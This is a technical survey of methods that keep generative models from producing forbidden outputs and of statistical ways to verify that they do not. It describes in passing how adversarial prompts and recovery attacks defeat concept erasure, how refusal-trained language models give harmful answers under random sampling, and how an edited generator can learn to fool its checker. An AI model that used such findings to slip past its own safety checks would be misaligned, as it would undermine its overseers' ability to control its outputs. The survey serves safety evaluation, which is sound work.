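Since the generator has to cross the gaps quickly, G(z) may lie in one if the generator is steep at z. Tanielian and colleagues measure this steepness by adding small random changes to z, usually ten, and seeing how much the output moves. Their method, Jacobian-based truncation, needs no retraining or labels and discards a chosen share of samples, taking those with the highest values.

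On a synthetic problem with nine clusters of points, keeping the 70% of samples with the lowest values removed almost everything between the clusters. The effect on images was smaller. For handwritten digits, keeping 80% of samples raised precision from 91.2% to 93.3% but lowered recall, the share of real data that the generator can match, from 93.7% to 91.8%. The discarded pictures included some that looked like both a 0 and a 6, but these figures imply that only about one in six of the discarded pictures failed to resemble a real digit.

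This kind of truncation suits a rule against malformed outputs, because the gaps contain such outputs. It does not remove well-formed pictures that are forbidden.

### Teaching a GAN to treat forbidden outputs as fakes

Kong and Chaudhuri change the weights of a trained GAN with three algorithms, one for each way of describing F. All three continue the GAN's adversarial training but change what the discriminator learns to reject.

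The first algorithm starts from a negation set. The discriminator learns to give high scores to allowed training images and low scores to a mixture of generated images and forbidden examples:

p_fake = λ · p_G + (1 − λ) · p_Ω.

Here p_G is the generator's distribution, p_Ω is a distribution over the forbidden examples, and λ sets the balance. The forbidden examples score badly, so the generator learns to avoid anything that resembles them. Kong and Chaudhuri prove that at the optimum the generator's distribution is exactly the data distribution restricted to allowed outputs. Real networks don't reach this optimum, and a continuous generator may be unable to.

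The second algorithm uses a yes-or-no checker in a simplified version of Hanneke and colleagues' rounds of sampling and checking. After each round, it continues training the GAN with the enlarged negation set. On MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, eight rounds take 68,000 checks, including one for each training image and 1,000 samples per round. That is far fewer than the worst-case counts in the theory, but the algorithm has no guarantee. Spreading the same 8,000 sample checks over 20 rounds left almost no forbidden digits, while four rounds left 0.028%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of checking more often, because 20 rounds also meant five times as much training.

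The third algorithm uses a differentiable classifier f, which gives low scores to forbidden outputs. When f(x) is below the threshold τ, training replaces the discriminator's score D(x) with

α + (D(x) − α) · f(x),

where α is the score that fakes should get. If α is 0.1, a convincing picture with D(x) = 0.9 and f(x) = 0.2 scores only 0.26. The generator gains little by making a forbidden picture realistic, and the gradient of f shows it which changes would help.

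The table gives the forbidden mass when F was the first category in each dataset (the digit zero in MNIST and airplanes in the other two). The figures after editing are averages over five runs.

| Dataset | Before | Forbidden examples | Rounds of checks | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11% | 0.0080% | 0.0064% | 0.0052% |
| CIFAR-10 | 13% | 0.75% | 0.76% | 1.16% |
| STL-10 | 6.2% | 0.088% | 0.077% | 0.116% |

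The edits took 8, 30 and 40 passes through the training data, compared with 200 for the original training. The same label classifier defines F for the second and third algorithms and evaluates the results, which could inflate their scores. But the first algorithm used the dataset's own labels and did about as well.

For comparison, Kong and Chaudhuri deleted the forbidden training images and others correlated with them, then trained a new CIFAR-10 model for 200 passes. It still produced airplanes 6.2% of the time, and another retrained model produced its forbidden category 10.1% of the time. The Gaussian deletion example showed how this can happen in one dimension, and these results show it happening in a neural network, though a small one by current standards.

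Redaction was much less effective against CIFAR-10 pictures that looked like several objects at once. At the threshold of 0.5, it lowered their share only from 2.3% to 1.7%, although overall image quality improved. A plausible reason is that these pictures lie between clusters of images that the generator must still produce, whereas airplanes form a separate cluster that it can stop producing.

None of these measurements shows that the remaining categories keep their relative frequencies. When Kong and Chaudhuri followed individual latent vectors through training, the forbidden pictures gradually turned into similar-looking pictures from other categories. If most zeros became sixes, for example, the generator would produce too many sixes.

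### Removing one feature and keeping the rest of the picture

Often the unwanted feature is only part of a picture, such as a pair of glasses. Moon, Cho and Kim try to remove such a feature without changing anything else in *Feature Unlearning for Pre-trained GANs and VAEs* (2024). (A VAE, or variational autoencoder, also turns a random vector into an output.) The method needs no training data, but a user must mark which generated pictures have the feature.

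The feature's direction in latent space is the average latent vector of the marked pictures minus the average of the others. A latent vector counts as having the feature if its component along this direction exceeds a threshold. Moon and colleagues move each such vector back to the threshold and run the original generator on it, which gives a version of the same picture without the feature. They then train a copy of the generator to produce this version from the original vector and to leave all other pictures unchanged.

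In StyleGAN, a GAN that generates detailed faces, the share of pictures with glasses fell from 6.16% to 0.19%, and the share with beards from 21.96% to 1.37%. FID rose from about 21 to between 24 and 26. Part of that rise is expected, because the comparison photographs still included the removed features.

In a separate study, 13 people removed glasses from a generator's outputs themselves, then compared faces generated from the same latent vector before and after the edit. In 45% of cases they judged that only the glasses had changed, in 43% that one or two other features had changed too, and in 12% that more had. Older people wear glasses more often in the training photographs, so the direction for glasses was partly a direction for age.

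Like projection, the method concentrates probability on the boundary, so the edited generator produces too many borderline faces. Sampling from a Gaussian cut off at the threshold would avoid this, but the result would no longer be the original face with the glasses removed.

Tiwary, Guha and colleagues (2023), in *Adapt then Unlearn*, look for a direction among the weights instead. They first fine-tune copies of the generator to produce only pictures with the unwanted feature. They then train the original generator on acceptable pictures, penalizing it for weights close to those of the copies. The penalty that usually worked best was exp(−α‖θ − θ_N‖²), where θ is the weights of the generator being trained, θ_N is those of a fine-tuned copy, and α is a constant. This penalty is largest when the two sets of weights are equal and shrinks as they move apart.

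With 1,000 labelled pictures from StyleGAN2, this removed 90% to 94% of faces with bangs, hats, bald heads or eyeglasses. FID rose from 5.3 to between 9.5 and 11.2. Moving the weights in the opposite direction from the fine-tuned copies removed a similar share of eyeglasses, but raised FID to 23.7 and changed related features. For example, removing bangs this way made faces look less female. Training on acceptable pictures without the penalty left about 10 percentage points more of the unwanted feature, for both bangs and hats.

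### Steering the activations of a language model

Language models can be steered by editing their activations, the numbers each layer computes for every token, since they have no single latent vector to edit. The simplest method adds a fixed vector to the activations. This vector is usually the difference between the average activations for desired and undesired text, as *GAPS* (2026) describes. Adding it at every step changes text that needed no correction and moves the activations away from their usual range.

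*LiSeCo* (2024) makes the smallest change that brings the activations into an allowed region, and makes none if they are already there. Suppose a trained linear classifier marks an activation vector h as allowed when w · h ≤ b. If h is outside this region, the nearest allowed point is

h′ = h − [ (w · h − b) / ‖w‖² ] · w.

With w = (3, 4), b = 5 and h = (3, 4), w · h is 25. The formula subtracts (2.4, 3.2) from h to give h′ = (0.6, 0.8), so w · h′ is 5. The calculation takes a few arithmetic operations per token, without search or gradients.

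The guarantee applies to activations, and it extends to the text only to the extent that the linear classifier captures what makes text forbidden. Even if the classifier captures this perfectly, the softmax gives every forbidden sentence a nonzero probability, so an operator who needs certainty still has to mask tokens or reject outputs.

More recent methods are designed to reduce side effects. For each number in the activations, *GAPS* fits one Gaussian to its values in desired text and another to its values in undesired text, and changes the number only if its current value fits the undesired Gaussian better. COAST, from *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026), computes the least disruptive change that achieves a chosen amount of steering without altering the length of the activation vector. Most steering research uses prompted models, but the same arithmetic would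 work on text that starts from an empty context.

### Erasing concepts from diffusion models

Concept erasure changes a text-to-image model so that it no longer depicts a chosen person, style or kind of content. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) distinguishes between making pictures of the concept improbable and interfering with the internal guidance that leads the model to the concept. The difference matters for unconditional generation because if an edit only breaks the connection between a phrase and a kind of picture, a sampler that never reads the phrase can produce that picture as often as before.

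Kong and Chaudhuri's method for prompted models edits only the part of the network that reads the prompt, which an unconditional model lacks. The edit gives a forbidden prompt the same internal representation as a harmless one. In a simple model where each label selects one column of a matrix, it copies the column for an allowed label over the column for the forbidden one. With a GAN that draws birds from descriptions, redacting a phrase such as "white belly" took about half an hour on one processor, whereas training the model had taken more than a day.

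Another group of methods uses sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to describe a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. *SAeUron* (2025) trains one on activations from every denoising step of Stable Diffusion, treating each patch of the picture separately. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) sets out the calculation. For an activation vector x, the autoencoder computes

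z = ReLU( W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc ),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It keeps only the k largest entries of z and multiplies them by a second matrix to reconstruct x. To remove a concept, *SAeUron* finds the features most closely associated with it and multiplies them by a negative number during sampling. With a multiplier of −1, a feature of strength 2 enters the reconstruction with strength −2, so the model subtracts the concept instead of adding it.

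The subtraction can produce activations unlike any that occurred in training. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2026) therefore uses the features only to find the patches that contain the concept. It then replaces the activations in those patches with activations from other parts of the same picture, which keeps them in the normal range. Both methods act on the picture's activations, so they might also work without a prompt, but they were developed for text-to-image models. They leave the original weights intact, and anyone who receives the model could remove the autoencoder as easily as a filter.

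Erasing one concept usually changes others. *SPEED* (2025) reports a test where an earlier method, ConAbl, erased Snoopy from Stable Diffusion. Pictures of Mickey Mouse, SpongeBob, Pikachu and Hello Kitty still matched their prompts about as well as before. But their FID from the original model's pictures was between 26 and 39, compared with 98 for Snoopy, so the edit had also altered characters it was meant to preserve. The score for how well pictures matched the Snoopy prompts fell only from 28.5 to 25.4, and unrelated characters scored about 27 on their own prompts.

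A safety score can also improve because the pictures get worse. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Kil, Nam and colleagues, 2026) found that common yes-or-no checkers often classify meaningless noise as safe. The paper instead uses a model that can interpret images to sort each picture into one of four groups: safe, partly unsafe, fully unsafe, or irrelevant to the prompt. A ruined picture then counts as a failure. An unconditional model has no prompt to compare with, so the equivalent is to measure fidelity alongside the forbidden mass.

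Methods also become outdated as generators change. Many either make small corrections over dozens of denoising steps or edit the representation of individual words. Choi and Yoon (2026), in *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing*, point out that newer flow models may take only four steps and spread the meaning of a prompt over the whole sentence. Their method changes the velocity directly, using the gradient of a safety classifier. With this method, a four-step model still produced unsafe pictures for 15.2% of the adversarial prompts in one collection and 7.5% in another. The method applies the classifier to the average of all the pictures that could result from the current state, and that average may look harmless even when half of those pictures are forbidden.

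Lu and colleagues tested erasure by trying adversarial prompts, probing what the model still represents, and examining what it generates in place of the erased concept. They found a tension between limiting side effects and resisting adversarial prompts. Researchers have sometimes recovered content that an edit appeared to have erased, and *Erased or Dormant?* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) reports critical limitations in two widely used methods. A low rate of forbidden outputs under test conditions is therefore weak evidence that an edited model has lost the ability to produce them.

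### Leaving the data out of training

A developer can instead leave the forbidden material out of the training data from the start. The table roughly compares this approach with editing, using studies of GANs and VAEs. It shows how much of the original rate of forbidden outputs remained after each treatment, so lower is better. The figures for bangs and beards come from Moon and colleagues, who made their comparison models by training the original generator further on data without the feature.

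| Forbidden content | Generator | Trained without it | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplanes | GAN, CIFAR-10 | 48% | 9% |
| Eyeglasses | StyleGAN2 | 41% | 6% |
| Hats | StyleGAN2 | 1% | 6% |
| Bangs | ProgGAN | 7% | 6% |
| Beards | VDVAE | 15% | 33% |

Neither approach is better in every case. A generator can sometimes assemble a forbidden output from allowed parts, and some forbidden examples may have stayed in the training data under the wrong label. The classifier may also have counted some allowed outputs as forbidden, which would affect both columns. Exclusion is therefore best suited to a category that is clearly labelled and hard to reconstruct from everything else.

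Biological sequence models are the best-known application. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA released by the Arc Institute and its partners in 2025, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes humans, other animals and plants. They reported that the model performed poorly on these viruses as a result. The developers could identify most of what they wanted to exclude because genome databases record which organism a sequence comes from, whereas no comparable labels exist for all the libel and nude pictures on the web.

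Excluding forbidden data from training remains effective after the weights are published, and it leaves no suppressed ability in the model, as an edit can. But the developer has to choose the forbidden set before training and train again to extend it. The model also becomes less useful for legitimate work on the excluded subject, such as research on the excluded viruses.

Poor performance on excluded sequences shows how badly the model predicts known viruses. It doesn't measure forbidden mass, which also depends on new sequences.

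## How can one verify that the whole forbidden set is covered?

A developer who says that a generator no longer produces forbidden outputs could mean three things. The weakest claim is that the generator rarely produces outputs in the forbidden set F, which a developer can test by drawing samples. Another claim is that the checker recognises everything in F. Testing this requires outputs whose correct labels come from a source other than the checker. The strongest claim is that the generator cannot produce any output in F. This needs a proof, because sampling cannot rule out outputs that have not been drawn.

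Evidence that a generator rarely produces outputs in the forbidden set F is often not evidence that a detector recognises everything in F, or the reverse. For example, a GAN may draw a zero only once in a million pictures whether or not anyone has a program that recognises zeros, and having a perfect zero detector doesn't by itself show how often the GAN draws them.

### What a clean test proves

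Suppose a tester draws n independent samples and a perfect checker flags none of them. If the forbidden mass is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. Setting it equal to 5% gives pn = −ln 0.05, or about 3. At 95% confidence, therefore,

p(F) ≤ 3/n.

If the checker flags none of n samples, the 95% upper bound on the generator's forbidden mass is about 3/n, because a generator with a larger forbidden mass would produce at least one flagged sample more than 95% of the time. The 99% bound is about 4.6/n. If the checker flags one sample, the 95% bound rises to about 4.7/n, and if it flags two, to about 6.3/n.

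Kong and Chaudhuri edited a digit GAN over 20 rounds and reported a forbidden mass of 0.0 × 10⁻⁴ from 50,000 samples. Finding no forbidden outputs in that many samples only bounds the forbidden mass below 6 × 10⁻⁵, so a service releasing a billion digits could still release 60,000 forbidden zeros. The version edited over eight rounds had a measured forbidden mass of 6.4 × 10⁻⁵, and a generator with that mass would produce no forbidden outputs in 50,000 samples about 4% of the time. The test is therefore barely large enough to tell the two versions apart.

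Certifying that the forbidden mass is below 10⁻⁹ takes about three billion clean samples, or almost a year at 100 samples per second. More generally, if a service will release N samples and its operator wants 95% confidence that the expected number of forbidden ones is below one, the test needs about 3N clean samples.

The bound also assumes a single test on fresh samples. Suppose a developer tries 20 edited models, each with a forbidden mass of exactly 3/n, and publishes one that passes. Each has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

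### The checker's mistakes carry over

If the checker has a miss rate of m, it flags a sample with probability p(F) · (1 − m), ignoring false alarms. A clean test then shows only that

p(F) ≤ 3 / ( n(1 − m) ).

With 50,000 samples, the bound rises from 6 × 10⁻⁵ to 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ if the checker misses 5% of forbidden outputs, and doubles if it misses 50%. If the checker never recognises some kind of forbidden output, the test gives no bound for that kind.

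The miss rate that matters is the one on the tested generator's outputs, and editing can raise it. The same label classifier guided the digit GAN's edit and scored the result, so the GAN may have learned to draw some zeros that the classifier mistakes for another digit. Kong and Chaudhuri suggest doing this deliberately to produce realistic pictures that the classifier gets wrong. In their version, the discriminator stays fixed while the generator learns to fool both it and the classifier. A person or a separately trained classifier would have to look at the edited GAN's samples to find out whether it does this by accident.

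### The sampling settings matter

A test result applies only to the settings that the tester used. For a language model, one of these is the temperature T. The sampler raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales, so a low temperature favours tokens that are already likely. If a forbidden token has a probability of 0.001 and the only alternative has 0.999, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces the forbidden token's probability to about one in a million. A test at 0.5 could therefore miss a forbidden token that is a thousand times as common at 1. Similarly, a test of a diffusion model applies only to the number of denoising steps used, and a test of a GAN that draws latent vectors only from near the centre of the Gaussian doesn't cover vectors farther out.

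Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, compared testing prompted models on their most probable tokens with sampling many answers at random. They put 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random draws per request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Repeating the first test would not have found more harmful answers, because a model that always picks the most probable token gives the same answer to a request every time.

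An automatic judge scored these answers, and with 10,000 draws per request, even a low false-alarm rate can distort the result. If every answer were harmless, a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 would still flag at least one answer for 63% of requests. The actual rate for Olmo-3-7B must have been well below one in 10,000, because the judge flagged answers to only 17.9% of its requests.

### Importance sampling

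Rare-event methods try to estimate a small forbidden mass without drawing billions of samples. Importance sampling draws from a different distribution q, the proposal, that enters F more often, and then corrects for the change:

p(F) = average over samples from q of [ p(x)/q(x) ] · 1(x in F),

where 1(x in F) is 1 for a forbidden output and 0 for an allowed one. The average is exactly right in the long run if q can produce every forbidden output that p can.

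For a GAN, the sampler can make this change in latent space, where the densities are easy to compute. Suppose the preimage of F is the region beyond a plane, w · z > 6, and that this region has a probability of about 10⁻⁹. The proposal shifts the centre of the Gaussian by 6 along w, so half of its samples are forbidden. A sample with w · z = s gets the weight e^(18 − 6s), which is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ at the plane and smaller beyond it. With 1,000 samples, the standard error of the estimated probability is about 8% of the true value.

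Suppose another forbidden region lies on the opposite side, where w · z < −5. Its probability is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, nearly 300 times that of the first region. The shifted sampler has a probability of only about 10⁻²⁸ of reaching this region, so in practice it never does. The estimate stays near 10⁻⁹, and one cannot tell from the samples that it is wrong. Importance sampling is therefore good at measuring a known part of F, but it cannot show that no other part exists.

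Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, were the first to test such methods systematically on language models. They drew random prompts from eight simple distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or Spanish words, and asked how often the model's most probable next token would be a given target token. The model was deterministic, so all the randomness came from the prompt, as it does from the latent vector in a GAN. The models were small transformers with one, two or four layers, and the target tokens had probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times, while the reference values came from 4.3 billion runs.

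Two of the methods used importance sampling. The first raised the probability of each input token according to its average effect on the target's score, treating each position separately. The second changed one token at a time in a random walk towards prompts with a high score for the target, which let it find combinations of tokens. The first did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones. Both beat the methods that extrapolated from the model's activations, but they often estimated zero because they found no prompt that triggered the target. To score these estimates, Wu and Hilton had to adjust them with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice.

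They also describe a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. No feasible search can find an input that gives a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random. Their best activation method relies on a similar assumption. It splits each activation vector into two uncorrelated parts, treats them as independent, and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,000 runs yield over four billion artificial samples.

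Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole answers from models with up to 14 billion parameters. To make a proposal distribution, they steered the model's activations towards harmful answers. They then blended the steered model with the original, or switched back to the original after a certain number of tokens, to keep the importance weights from varying too widely. The method matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of about 10⁻⁴. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) makes its proposal distribution by perturbing the model's weights instead.

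Some of the estimates were far too small for plain sampling to confirm. Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4 would answer a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender harmfully with a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹², compared with 1.5 × 10⁻³ for a paraphrase of the same request. They checked their estimates against plain sampling only for requests where 10,000 draws included at least one harmful answer, so the comparison did not test the smallest estimates.

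### Multilevel splitting

Splitting reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. It needs a score s(x) that rises as an output gets closer to F, with x in F when s(x) ≥ τ. For levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = τ, and with L₀ low enough to include every output,

p(F) = Pr(s ≥ L₁ | s ≥ L₀) · Pr(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) · … · Pr(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_{K−1}).

A sampler might start with 1,000 outputs and set L₁ so that the best 100 pass. It discards the rest, copies the survivors until there are 1,000 again, and changes each copy at random while keeping its score above L₁. It then sets L₂ in the same way. If a tenth of the outputs pass each time, nine levels reach a probability of 10⁻⁹. The final estimate is the product of the nine estimated fractions, so if each is 10% too high, the estimate is about 2.4 times the true value.

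A yes-or-no checker is not enough for this because it gives every allowed output the same score. The method can also fail when the score is misleading. If outputs must pass through a low-scoring region on the way to F, the sampler discards them before they get there.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used splitting on the same small transformers. They changed the activations just before the model's last step instead of the prompts, which are made of separate tokens and are hard to change gradually. The score was the target token's lead over its strongest rival. To keep the activations realistic, they fitted a distribution to activations from ordinary prompts and sampled from it.

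The importance-sampling methods again gave estimates of zero for many of the rarest targets. The method that recombines activations avoided zeros but gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest tokens. Splitting was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from one token to another. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, splitting had the lowest error on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied for the lowest on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, the method that recombines activations was better.

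Even the reference values are uncertain for a probability of 10⁻⁹, because 4.3 billion runs produce the target only about four times, which gives a standard error of about 48%. The sampler may also find activations that no prompt could produce. Parulekar and Liu therefore describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not safety certification.

### Splitting a text while the model writes it

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that splits partial texts instead of finished outputs. The model writes many texts at once, each with a weight. At regular checkpoints, the method sorts the unfinished texts into groups, copies or removes texts until each group has about the same number, and shares each group's total weight among its texts. For example, suppose 10 of 1,000 texts are in a promising group with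 a total weight of 0.01. The method might copy them until there are 500, each with a weight of 0.00002, and cut the other 990 down to 500, each with a weight of 0.00198. The estimate is the total weight of the finished texts that are in F.

Every token still comes from the original model, so the estimate is right on average however the method forms the groups. A single run can still be unreliable, because an estimator that is right on average can return zero nine times out of ten and a large overestimate the other time. The table shows results for TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories. The model continued a fixed opening, and F was the set of highly toxic stories. LMTailRisk is the method of Angell and colleagues, and Twisted SMC learns a proposal that steers a batch of partial texts.

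| Method | Average estimate | Runs that returned zero |
|---|---|---|
| Twisted SMC | 1.37 × 10⁻⁵ | 12.5% |
| LMTailRisk | 1.67 × 10⁻⁵ | 10.9% |
| Weighted Ensemble, random groups | 2.14 × 10⁻⁵ | 91.2% |
| Weighted Ensemble, grouped by toxicity score | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.9% |
| Weighted Ensemble, grouped by activations, then by score | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9% |

The reference value was 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, from about a million plain samples. Each method drew 14,336 samples, and plain sampling with that many would have found no toxic stories 84% of the time. Grouping by activations helped because the first few words of a story rarely show whether it will turn toxic, while the model's internal state may already contain some sign of it. But the gain in accuracy was modest, since plain sampling would have needed only about 2.2 times as many samples to match the best version. Plain sampling was also more efficient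 than the version that used the toxicity score alone.

The method also worked on Llama-3.1-8B with harmful requests, though the probabilities were much higher. For one request about illegal goods, 10,000 plain samples gave an estimated probability of 0.25% for a harmful answer. Twisted SMC returned zero in all five runs, and the best version of Weighted Ensemble gave 0.31%.

### Transition path sampling

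Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, borrowed a method from physics, where researchers use it to study rare changes in molecules. It samples from a tilted distribution,

p_λ(x) = p(x) · e^(λφ(x)) / Z(λ),

where φ is a score, λ sets how strongly the sampler favours high scores, and Z(λ) makes the probabilities sum to one. The sampler revises one complete text many times, as in the Markov chain Monte Carlo method for masked text, but the original model writes each new ending without a mask. If all texts have the same length, the new text x′ replaces x with probability

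min{ 1, e^(λ(φ(x′) − φ(x))) }.

The tilted samples contain too many high scores, so the method reweights them to recover the original probability:

p(F) = average over samples from p_λ of Z(λ) · e^(−λφ(x)) · 1(x in F).

Suppose one text in a million scores 10 and all the others score 0. With λ = 1.4, Z is about 2.2, and 55% of the tilted samples score 10. Each of these has a weight of 1.83 × 10⁻⁶, and multiplying that weight by 55% gives the correct answer of one in a million. In practice Z is unknown, so Dorman and colleagues ran the sampler at several values of λ and used the overlap between the samples to solve for all the Z values together.

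They applied this to TinyStories-8M, which wrote 100-token continuations of one fixed opening. The score was a standard index of reading difficulty, and the rare event was a text far too difficult for a child. With about 400 million generated tokens, path sampling reached levels of difficulty that plain sampling did not reach with the same number of tokens. When they doubled the length of the runs, some estimates for the rarest texts changed by nearly their own size. They conclude that these estimates probably have the right order of magnitude but could still change substantially. Like splitting, path sampling needs a score that changes gradually. The basic version uses only the completed texts, so it can run on a model that researchers can access only through an online service.

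### From a small test to a large deployment

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolated instead. For each of a few hundred test prompts, they measured the probability p that the model would respond in a particular harmful way. They then used the ten highest values to predict the worst prompt in a much larger set. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, suggests that the transformed score ψ = −log(−log p) should follow a straight line in the tail. If Q(n) is the score that one prompt in n exceeds, then

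log(1/n) = a · Q(n) + b, so Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a,

where a is negative. In other words, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the exponent of p by the same factor. If the worst prompt in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁶, the forecast is 10⁻⁴·⁵ for 10,000 prompts and about 10⁻³·⁴ for 100,000.

In tests on several Claude models, Jones and colleagues used up to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among up to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The team did not study what happens when deployment prompts differ in kind from test prompts, as they would if attackers adapted.

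This kind of extrapolation is less useful for an unconditional generator. The chance that at least one of N samples is forbidden is exactly 1 − (1 − p(F))ᴺ, so the only unknown is p(F).

### Does the checker recognise all of F?

One can test a checker by running it on outputs that people have labelled as forbidden. The 3/n bound applies here too, so if the checker recognises all of 300 forbidden examples, its miss rate on examples of that sort is below 1% at 95% confidence. But the generator may produce a different mix. Suppose the test set is 1% drawings and 99% photographs, and the checker recognises every forbidden photograph but no forbidden drawing. Its miss rate is 1% on the test set, but 90% on a generator whose forbidden outputs are 90% drawings and 10% photographs.

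Testing on the generator's own outputs solves this, but it takes a lot of labelling when F is rare. Suppose a checker flags 950 of a million samples, all correctly, and a reviewer finds nothing forbidden in 3,000 of the samples that passed. This suggests that less than 0.1% of the samples that passed are forbidden. But 0.1% of nearly a million is about 1,000, so the checker may have missed more forbidden outputs than it caught.

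A tester can also hold out a whole kind of forbidden output. If a checker should recognise seven kinds of harm, the tester trains it on six, measures how often it catches the seventh, and repeats this for each kind. If the checker misses the held-out kinds, it has learned a list of cases rather than what they have in common. Passing the test shows that it generalises across the seven known kinds, but not that it would catch a kind nobody thought to list.

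Comparing the results of two checkers gives an estimate of how many forbidden outputs both missed. Suppose checker A catches 80 forbidden outputs, B catches 60, and 48 are on both lists. B caught 60% of the outputs that A caught. If the checkers make their mistakes independently, B also caught 60% of all the forbidden outputs, so there are 60/0.6 = 100 in total. Together the two found 92, which leaves 8 that both missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The weakness is the assumption of independence, because checkers trained on similar data tend to miss the same things. If neither checker can recognise some kind of forbidden output, the estimate would still be 100 even if there were 500 more outputs of that kind.

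None of these tests can reveal a category that nobody has named. Suppose people have described a forbidden set F, but would also forbid a category C if they knew about it. A test can distinguish F from the larger set that includes C only if it contains something from C that someone has labelled as forbidden, and by then someone has noticed C. This limit is separate from the impossibility results for filters, and it would apply even to a checker that followed its instructions perfectly.

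It can help to have reviewers read outputs without a list. If they read 3,000 random samples and note anything they object to, they will probably find any category that makes up more than 0.1% of the output, provided they recognise the harm. Rare-event methods can find stranger cases. When Dorman and colleagues searched for texts with extreme reading difficulty, many of those they found were highly repetitive. One repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times, and the model still assigned it quite a high probability. The search found such texts only because they happened to score highly on the chosen index.

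Once someone names a new category, some test results are easier to update than others. Liu and colleagues estimated the probability of toxic stories above a strict threshold, then lowered the threshold without drawing new samples. At the lowest threshold, the two methods that had built their proposals around the original definition gave estimates about 60% too low, while the best version of Weighted Ensemble was within 2%. It had kept ordinary samples as well as extreme ones, so it already had examples of the newly forbidden stories. This only partly tests how a method handles an unnamed category, because the new stories were milder examples of toxicity. An unrelated category might appear in the stored samples no more often than in plain samples from the model.

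### Proving that a forbidden text is unreachable

Many generators can reach every output, including those in F. An ordinary language model gives every text a positive probability, and any continuous sampler whose last step adds Gaussian noise has positive density everywhere. One can prove that no reachable output lies in F only if something in the sampler, such as masking, excludes outputs completely.

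If automata describe both the masking rule and the forbidden texts, a computer can carry out the proof by exhaustive search. The search starts from the pair of initial states and follows every token that the mask allows from each pair it reaches, until no new pairs appear. If it never reaches a pair in which the text so far is forbidden, no output is in F. Because the search covers every token the model could choose, the proof holds for any weights, including after retraining.

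For the rule against "11", the search finds two pairs, neither forbidden, and stops. The search is more informative when a mask has a mistake. If the mask for "bomb" blocks only the single token spelled that way, the search finds the route through "b" and "omb" and reports it as a counterexample.

The number of pairs is at most the product of the two automata's state counts. A mask with 57,000 states, the size that Dang and Ermon reported for one set of database rules, combined with a ten-state rule gives at most 570,000 pairs. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the search takes at most about 73 billion steps, which a computer can manage. The search proves that the two automata are consistent, but an error in the program that applies the mask could still let a forbidden text through.

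### Proving that a forbidden picture is unreachable

Computers usually produce random numbers from a finite seed, so a picture generator can produce only finitely many pictures, even if it has infinitely many latent vectors in theory. If a GAN computes each picture from a 32-bit seed, it can produce at most 4.3 billion pictures. An operator could generate and check them all in 50 days at 1,000 pictures per second. This takes about 1.4 times as many pictures as the three billion samples needed to certify a rate of 10⁻⁹, and if the checker is reliable, it shows whether the generator can produce any forbidden picture. The method is impractical for a 64-bit seed, because checking every picture at the same speed would take more than 500 million years.

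Alternatively, bound propagation can check a whole region of latent space at once. It starts with a range for each latent number and calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain each value in the network. If the final ranges do not overlap F, no latent vector in the region leads to a forbidden output.

The calculated ranges are often too wide. For example, a network might receive a number z between −1 and 1 and output ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). This sum equals the absolute value of z, so it never exceeds 1. But each term can range from 0 to 1, so the calculated range for the sum is 0 to 2. If outputs above 1.5 are forbidden, the proof fails even though the network can't produce them. Splitting the input region at zero solves this, because one term is always zero in each half, so the calculated range for each half is 0 to 1.

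Splitting quickly becomes impractical with more latent numbers. Halving the range of each of 100 numbers creates about 10³⁰ regions. The Gaussian is also unbounded, so a proof over a finite box doesn't cover every latent vector. If the box spans −5 to 5 for each of 100 latent numbers, the vectors outside it have a total probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁵. The operator can exclude them by redrawing any latent vector that falls outside. A proof that covers only some regions still limits the forbidden mass, which can't exceed the total probability of the unproved regions.

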